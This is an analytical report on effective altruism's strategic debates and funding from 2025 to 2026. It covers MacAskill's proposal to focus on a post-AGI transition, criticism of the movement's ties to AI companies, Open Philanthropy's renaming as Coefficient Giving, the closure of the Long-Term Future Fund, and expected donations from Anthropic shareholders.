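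4. No existing movement does this better. The rationalists, the community around LessWrong, care more about thinking well than about doing good. Professional AI safety avoids first-principles moral argument, and the School for Moral Ambition, a newer movement, does not focus on AI. Starting another movement would be slow and would probably fail.

Koehler admitted that she didn't know the alternatives well. The third step is the most open to criticism, and Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, criticized it directly. She called EA's AI safety work "a talent program for Anthropic". She thought EA had settled on getting people into powerful jobs at AI companies and would not reconsider, and that recruiting more young people into such a culture would not teach them to think flexibly.

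Ben West replied that he was also often annoyed when people in EA preferred the pay and status of AI companies to work he considered more valuable. But in his experience, people in EA did a disproportionate share of the unglamorous work. He said they usually made up less than 25% of misuse teams at the leading companies, but more than 80% of the least glamorous safety projects he had worked on. Elmore answered that the overall effect of training people for safety work was still that they ended up at the companies.

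West and Elmore could both be right, because West described who works on each kind of project and Elmore described where people from EA go. If 20% of a 100-person company team and 80% of a ten-person project come from EA, the company team has 20 people from EA and the project has eight. Neither had the career figures that would settle the question. Even good figures would not address Elmore's other complaint, that friendships and shared careers make people in EA reluctant to oppose the companies.

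### MacAskill's third way

Two weeks later, MacAskill (2025) posted *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, the most popular of the year's strategy posts, with 477 karma. Like Koehler's post, it began as a memo for the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of people who lead EA organisations. MacAskill rejected two attitudes he kept meeting. People in AI safety tended to see EA as a legacy movement that had helped them notice AI early and could now fade away. Others wanted EA to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving.

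MacAskill proposed instead that EA should make a good transition to a post-AGI society one of its main missions. He listed eleven areas to add to the existing five (global health, factory farming, AI safety, pandemics, and work on EA itself). Several concern the AIs themselves: how they should behave, whether their welfare matters, and what economic and political rights they should have. Others concern human society: coups carried out with AI, the protection of democracy, mass persuasion, using AI to improve collective decisions, and "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose control of society without a coup. The rest are the governance of space, the risk of suffering on an enormous scale, and research on overall priorities.

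He gave rough targets for the change:

- At least 30% of the material in EA courses should cover causes other than AI safety, pandemics, animals and global health.
- About half of public online debate should be about the post-AGI transition.
- About 15% of people should work mainly on the new areas, rising to 30% or more, and at least half should have them in mind as a possible move within a few years.

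MacAskill gave no calculation for these numbers. He argued that the new areas together are at least as important as technical alignment and pandemics, and that far fewer people work on them. A technical safety researcher at some companies could start at about $1 million a year, including shares, whereas a public campaigner earns much less and faces much more abuse. He also thought the new problems suited people who follow arguments to unpopular conclusions and change their minds quickly.

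He thought EA could be principles-first without giving every old cause its usual share. He compared it to Y Combinator, a start-up investor that will back any kind of company but had recently put most of its money into AI firms because it expected the best returns there. He worried that people used "principles-first" as cover for keeping the same causes. David Reinstein, an economist, asked him for a prominent example of this.

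### Adrift, and worried about its image

MacAskill called EA "intellectually adrift". He found the Forum underwhelming and thought LessWrong was a better place to get a serious response to an essay. Experienced people still produced plenty of good analysis, but they kept it in private documents and chat channels. He wanted them to post more and to be open about their connection with EA. Few people want to write where nobody interesting is writing, so a modest push might be enough to bring them back. LessWrong had recovered from a similar decline.

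MacAskill had quoted Claire Zabel as an earlier advocate of recruiting people directly to existential risk. She agreed that this approach had gone too far, but said most of the people who had gone quiet still held EA's values and were busy acting on them. An academic, lilly, pointed out that much serious writing had moved to magazines and journals, where editors test it and more people read it. These replies make the Forum's decline look less like a decline of EA's thinking, though they don't help a newcomer who wants to join the conversation.

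MacAskill also blamed a "PR mentality" that EA's leaders had adopted after FTX, in which they asked what is good for EA's brand before asking what is true and important. He thought this had failed even as public relations, since its main effect had been to make online discussion decline. He argued that EA would attract controversy whatever it did, so a little more would harm it less than people feared.

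MacAskill's diagnosis is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Forum usage and conference applications both fell after FTX, and usage had been flat for about a year when he wrote, so the scandal explains the decline about as well as caution about the brand does. David Moss, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, argued that suppressing an awkward idea is corrosive, but that EA did too little testing of how people understand its wording. For example, he wondered whether people would take "extinction from AI" literally or as a metaphor for job losses. MacAskill agreed that this kind of care over wording was valuable.

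### Culture or growth

CEA was spending 2025 trying to make EA grow, and MacAskill was glad it had succeeded. But he thought the next bit of effort would do more good if it went into EA's culture, meaning how well the movement decides what to do with its people and money. In a footnote he borrowed a standard formula from economics:

V = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

V is the good that EA does, K its money, L its labour, and A its culture, institutions and knowledge. The exponent α measures how much depends on money. MacAskill put it below 0.5 for work on existential risk and the long-run future, because he thought results there depended more on labour than on money. With α at 0.4, and with both V and the value of one more worker set at 100 to start with, the formula gives:

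| Change | V | Gain from improving A by 10% | Value of one more worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Money doubles | 132 | 13.2 | 132 |
| Labour doubles | 152 | 15.2 | 76 |
| Both double | 200 | 20 | 100 |

Doubling the money alone raises output by only about 32%. Once money and labour have both doubled, a 10% improvement in culture does twice as much good as before, while an extra worker adds no more than before. MacAskill expected money and labour to grow quickly, with billions of dollars in new donations from people holding shares in AI companies. He added that recruitment takes years to produce results, which is a problem if timelines are short, and that organisations neglect culture because it is hard to measure.

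The second row weakens the argument because, if money grows much faster than labour, the value of an additional worker rises as fast as the value of a better culture, and the formula supports recruitment just as strongly. MacAskill acknowledged that labour was the tighter constraint for now, but he expected fellowships to train more people and organisations to buy more and more of their labour from AI.

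The formula also omits the work needed to improve culture by 10%. If changing the habits of a movement twice as large takes twice as much work, the advantage in the last row disappears. MacAskill, who asked economists to suggest a better model, thought some improvements were easy, and his case depends more on that judgement than on the formula.

### Doing good without new ideas

Nick Laing liked the proposal but thought MacAskill was judging EA as a source of ideas and overlooking what its members achieve. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, had raised $310 million in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy, its highest total. Charities that began in EA were winning large budgets from outside it, and campaigners were making progress against factory farming. Laing also warned against moving people to the next cause too quickly, because they would lose skills and contacts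 that had taken years to build.

MacAskill answered that the question for EA is whether people are doing the most good, and that a long list of successes doesn't show that they are. He expected the next twenty years to bring more change than the last two centuries, so he thought it would be surprising if the priorities EA had chosen beforehand were still right. He also argued that movements tend to get stuck, citing environmentalists who still oppose nuclear power as one example.

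This is a strong reply to Laing's list, but it supports the search for new priorities better than it supports MacAskill's eleven. Jakob Lohmar made a related point in the thread. He argued that comparing causes becomes more valuable if EA might have ten or twenty serious ones instead of five, but that MacAskill had emphasized investing in the new causes more than finding out which ones deserve investment.

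MacAskill conceded that the new areas had few organisations or fellowships to join. He expected that for a time a few people would do the research and build the institutions while most worked elsewhere, ready to switch later. AI takeover and pandemics had been at a similar stage around 2014. The commenter cb thought that poor early work could do harm in such young fields, where feedback and mentors are scarce, and that people in EA overrate speculative philosophy because they enjoy it. cb nevertheless reached a similar conclusion, that people might keep the areas in mind for a move in three or four years, though that is most of the time left for someone who expects AGI in five.

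### If AGI comes soon

Short timelines weaken the proposal in a second way. MacAskill admitted that the new work is less valuable if AGI arrives within about three years, but he thought slower scenarios also mattered and that people could influence them more deliberately. He applied this to student groups, many of which had switched from EA to AI safety. He argued that a typical member is 20 and needs about three years before contributing much to AI safety. By then, in 2028 at the earliest, it may be too late to affect whether AI is under control, but questions about power and AI rights will still be open. But students entering the new fields face at least the same delay, so the argument works only if those questions stay open after AGI arrives.

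RobertM, another commenter, doubted that they would. He argued that once superintelligent AI exists, humans will almost certainly no longer be in control, and most of the list will matter only to the extent that it helped produce a friendly AI.

The philosopher Toby Ord showed that other problems can still be worth working on even if an AI takeover is very likely. Suppose there is a 90% chance of takeover and, if we avoid it, a 90% chance of wasting most of the future's value in some other way. The chance of a near-best future is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Eliminating either risk raises it to 10%, but halving both raises it to 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%.

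MacAskill tried a less favourable case, with a 90% chance of takeover and half the remaining value at stake from other problems. The expected value of the future starts at 5% of the best possible. Eliminating takeover risk raises it to 50%, and halving both problems raises it to 41%, though he thought halving both would probably be easier. But halving takeover risk alone raises it to 27.5%, while halving the other problems alone raises it to only 7.5%. In this case the new areas have to be much easier to make progress on, which they may be, given how few people work there.

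Wei Dai, a computer scientist, objected that some of the new problems might take decades to solve because they depend on hard philosophical questions, such as what consciousness is. A movement whose members had built careers and reputations on proposed solutions could then obstruct the pause on AI that Dai thought was necessary.

MacAskill also favoured slowing down, but he argued that short delays bring most of the benefit. Extending the period of fastest AI progress from six months to a year might be worth at least as much as extending it from ten years to twenty, and would be far easier. Dai replied that this changes if several problems must all be solved, and illustrated this with a formula. If its time variable is read as years of pause, a single problem has a 50% chance of being solved with no pause, 75% after ten years and 87.5% after twenty. The chance of solving all four of a set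 of such problems is about 6%, 32% and 59%, so the second decade helps about as much as the first.

The figures are invented, but they show that MacAskill's preference for short delays depends on how many of his own causes have to succeed. He could reply that partial success still has value, but there would still be a danger that a profession that benefits from optimism will be too optimistic.

MacAskill was still making his case in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in February 2026, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), where he gave particular attention to how AIs behave. He expected AI to do more and more of the world's work and advise its leaders, while a handful of people inside AI companies decided its dispositions. He wanted AIs to have some concern for society without promoting one moral view. He also predicted that AI rights and welfare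 would become a mainstream subject within five years.

His long-term aim was now "viatopia", a state in which society can steer itself towards a good future without having to decide in advance what that future is. The shortage of jobs he had conceded in October remained. He said most AI companies had too few people working on character, and Google DeepMind reportedly had no team for it.

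## Who pays: Coefficient Giving, EA Funds and money from AI companies

The new fields that MacAskill wanted people to enter also needed funding. In 2025 much of EA relied on the fortune of one married couple, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and former journalist Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, gave its money on the advice of Open Philanthropy.

This leaves EA exposed in two ways. If the couple lost their money or their interest, many organisations would lose their income at once, as FTX's grantees did in 2022. And a project that Open Philanthropy's staff misjudged had few other places to apply. The Centre for Effective Altruism listed "overdependence on a single funder" among its reasons for seeking more donors. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy conceded that it held a concentrated share of philanthropic funding for AI safety and asked other funders to correct its blind spots,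 according to *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, a March 2026 article in Transformer, whose main funder is the same organisation.

### Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving

On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in the announcement (Coefficient Giving, 2025) that the organization had always meant to advise many donors and had stayed separate from Good Ventures for that reason. He thought donors had plenty of money they weren't yet giving. Three quarters of the richest American billionaires have so far given away less than 5% of their fortunes, and donors often told his staff that they weren't confident they could find outstanding things to fund.

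Coefficient Giving's old name, Open Philanthropy, had caused confusion. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its communications director wrote that many outsiders thought Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were the same thing. Coefficient Giving also told Forum readers that some journalists had thought it was part of OpenAI. "Open" partly referred to a level of transparency the organisation had given up. In its early years it published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, but it found this impractical as it grew. A naming agency suggested "Coefficient", meaning a number that multiplies whatever is next to it.

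Coefficient Giving's main practical change was to turn its programmes into funds that other donors can join. The model was its Lead Exposure Action Fund, to which twelve partners had committed over $125 million. Philanthropists had previously given $10–15 million a year to the problem. Coefficient Giving also offers free advice, aimed at people who want to give more than $250,000 a year. It kept its criteria for choosing causes, its partnership with Good Ventures and its support for EA organisations such as CEA.

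Donors who join a single fund choose the cause themselves, so the overall split of money between causes may differ from the one Coefficient Giving thinks best. Coefficient Giving told Forum readers it was comfortable with this. But this means new donors to work on lead exposure or malaria don't reduce an AI safety group's dependence on Good Ventures, unless Good Ventures moves its own money in response.

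Discussion on the Forum was mostly about the name. Several readers found it nerdy or clunky, though they accepted the reasons for a change. One asked whether broad appeal mattered to an organisation looking for multimillionaires, and was told that most multimillionaires dislike such names too. Less noticeably, the organisation has become harder to study because each fund now lists its own featured grants and the central database is gone.

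### How much came from other donors

In his announcement, Berger put the total given with Good Ventures at over $4 billion. Other donors gave more than $100 million in 2024 and had more than doubled that by November 2025. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger wrote that the full-year total was over $1 billion, up by more than 50%, and that over $200 million of it came from donors other than Good Ventures.

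The share from other donors therefore rose from roughly 15% to 20%. But Good Ventures' contribution also grew, from about $550 million to $800 million, a larger dollar increase than that of all other donors combined. The outside money went mostly to global health. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025) quoted Tuna as saying that most of the funding partners are not part of EA. They therefore seem unlikely to take over paying for conferences or student groups.

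Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million to $157 million in 2025. When security work and efforts to bring people into the field are included, the total rose from $168 million to $351 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

### EA Funds

CEA's own attempt to diversify was much smaller. On 1 July 2025 it merged with EA Funds, which pools individual donations into four funds: animal welfare, global health, EA infrastructure and the long-term future. EA Funds said in the announcement that it wanted to become a reliable choice for anyone who wants to give effectively but doesn't know where to begin.

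The Animal Welfare Fund raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. CEA credited the fund's full-time chair, Karolina Sarek. The other three funds had no full-time chair, and CEA kept them in maintenance mode until it could hire one.

One of these was the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. It specialised in small early grants, increasingly for AI safety. It never got its relaunch, and in 2026 its managers decided to close it. In *Closing the LTFF*, the fund's head, Caleb Parikh, explained that the managers had more valuable things to do, and that the grants he was most excited about often created the most legal risk for CEA. These included grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and for work close to policy. CEA's constraints shaped which grants he would consider. He thought CEA's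 caution was reasonable, but his experience suggests that a fund inside the movement's central organisation will struggle to back what other funders avoid.

EA Funds replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head and about $1 million to start with, and typically makes grants below $150,000. The old fund's former managers will distribute up to three-quarters of its balance, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new scheme in which several funders, including Moskovitz, choose whose evaluations to trust and split the cost of projects that more than one of them wants to fund.

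CEA also tried to get more people to give. The Forum's 2025 giving season produced a record 113 posts, and 54 organisations took part in Marginal Funding Week, when charities explain what they would do with extra money. At CEA's conferences, 151 people pledged to give 10% of their income and 205 made trial pledges. Giving What We Can, which runs the pledge, estimates that each full pledge leads to $15,000 in additional giving over its lifetime, and counts a trial pledge as a tenth of a full one. By that estimate, the conference pledges are worth about $2.6 million, which is roughly what Coefficient Giving spent per day in 2025.

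### Preparing for the AI money

In October 2025, MacAskill predicted that people with shares in AI companies would soon give billions. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics, expected the same. He argued in December, as Transformer recounted, that if a lot of money will reach your favourite charities next year, your own donation is worth more now.

Suppose a charity will receive $2 million this year and $8 million next year, and that each doubling of its budget does the same amount of good. An extra dollar then does four times as much good this year as next year. Charities also need time to hire people before they can use larger sums, which is another reason to give early. Both arguments depend on the money arriving. If it doesn't, a charity that expanded in preparation could have to lay people off.

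Most of the expected money is at Anthropic, whose founders have long-standing ties to EA. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, works there and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Fortune (2026) reported in January that all seven founders had promised to give away 80% of their wealth. That was about $21 billion at the valuations Fortune cited, and Transformer put it at $38 billion in March.

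Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, set out the three ways in which the money could reach charities:

- Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. It has announced no timetable for giving the money away.
- About half of the staff take part in a scheme to donate shares. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff, and one for newer staff. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion, which would bring in a further $53 billion from the company.
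- The founders' 80% was worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company's filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable" and says they are not legally binding.

The share the founders had promised was worth more than five times as much as in January, though none of them had promised a larger one. Its value could also fall. The stock opened at $111.50 on its first day and closed at $87.64 two sessions later.

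Little of this money is available yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. Donors can also put their shares in donor-advised funds, accounts that bring an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on.

The gifts and commitments Canelakes could document were mostly for other causes: $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that teaches charities to use AI, and $50 million for nonprofits around San Francisco. The closest to EA's concerns was $40 million for Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives helping workers displaced by AI as its main example of what the new fund might do. So we can infer little from the fund's $74 billion about how much EA charities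 will get. The employees' pledges are better evidence for MacAskill's prediction. They could already be worth billions to EA if even a tenth of the donors share its priorities.

### Paying the people who check on you

Some Forum users worried about what such money would do to AI safety. Transformer quoted one who expected donors from the industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". The user also thought critics could easily portray organisations that took the money as a lobbying arm for Anthropic's shareholders.

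In February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy recommended that AI companies have their safety claims reviewed by outside bodies with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the kind of nonprofit that might do the reviewing. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from AI companies.

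The worry applies mostly to groups that evaluate Anthropic or want to restrict it, since a malaria charity has no reason to go easy on an AI company. A direct bribe is less likely than a slow selection effect, in which groups that share the donors' outlook grow and groups that campaign for a pause do not. Refusing the money, as METR does, protects one organisation but not the field, and only organisations that can find money elsewhere can do it.

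### A billion dollars for GiveWell

Coefficient Giving kept funding global health even though it expected AI to change the world soon. In December 2025 it set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, a little over 10% of its planned giving (*Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026*, 2025). Good Ventures' assets had grown by about 50% in two years. GiveWell had not expected support to continue past 2025.

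Seven months later, Coefficient Giving raised the figure to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives an explanation close to Kaufman's. Coefficient Giving expected much more money for global health in future years, from Good Ventures and others, so it wanted to fill the best funding gaps now and help charities grow. It also thought that AI, if it goes well, could make the world so much richer that poor countries would need less aid later.

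To spend this much, it had to accept less good per dollar, so it raised the most it would pay to save a year of healthy life from about $50 to about $100. Some of the money went into its largest grant ever, $276 million for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which Coefficient Giving announced with GiveWell.

Some Forum users were unhappy about the GiveWell increase. Dalva, in *Eric Dalva's quick takes*, objected to its size on the assumption that it came at the expense of other causes, and was much less opposed if it didn't. It probably didn't come at the expense of AI work, since Coefficient Giving was also on course to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, security and field-building in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Coefficient Giving called the GiveWell increase a one-off surge, but planned to keep expanding its AI work for as long as it found good opportunities.

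The surge also made GiveWell more dependent on Coefficient Giving, which provided about a quarter of the money GiveWell raised in 2024. Other donors gave $307 million that year. If they give the same amount in 2026, Coefficient Giving's share will be about three-quarters.

### More funders, but similar fortunes

In AI safety, other funders are catching up. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a list that a Forum user compiled in 2026, gives these rough figures, many of them best guesses:

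| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1,000 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Others | about $30 million | about $50 million |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72% to 56%. Some grants appear twice in the list, and the forecasts may be wrong, but the share is probably falling. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, accounts for more than half of the fall.

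The number of funders is a poor guide to how safe the funding is, because their fortunes may rise and fall together. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit personally. But the stake can still fund more grants when Anthropic's shares rise. Coefficient Giving has said that much of the future funding it expects depends on "extremely volatile assets", which it did not name, and that the money may well never arrive. If AI shares collapsed, EA could lose much of its existing funding as well as the new money.

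EA's funding had therefore diversified only a little by the end of 2025, and mostly in global health. During 2026 AI safety gained more funders, but several of its funders, old and new, depend on the success of the companies whose work they want to make safe. The largest source of money that does not obviously depend on AI is still the tens of thousands of people who give through GiveWell, and their money goes to global health.
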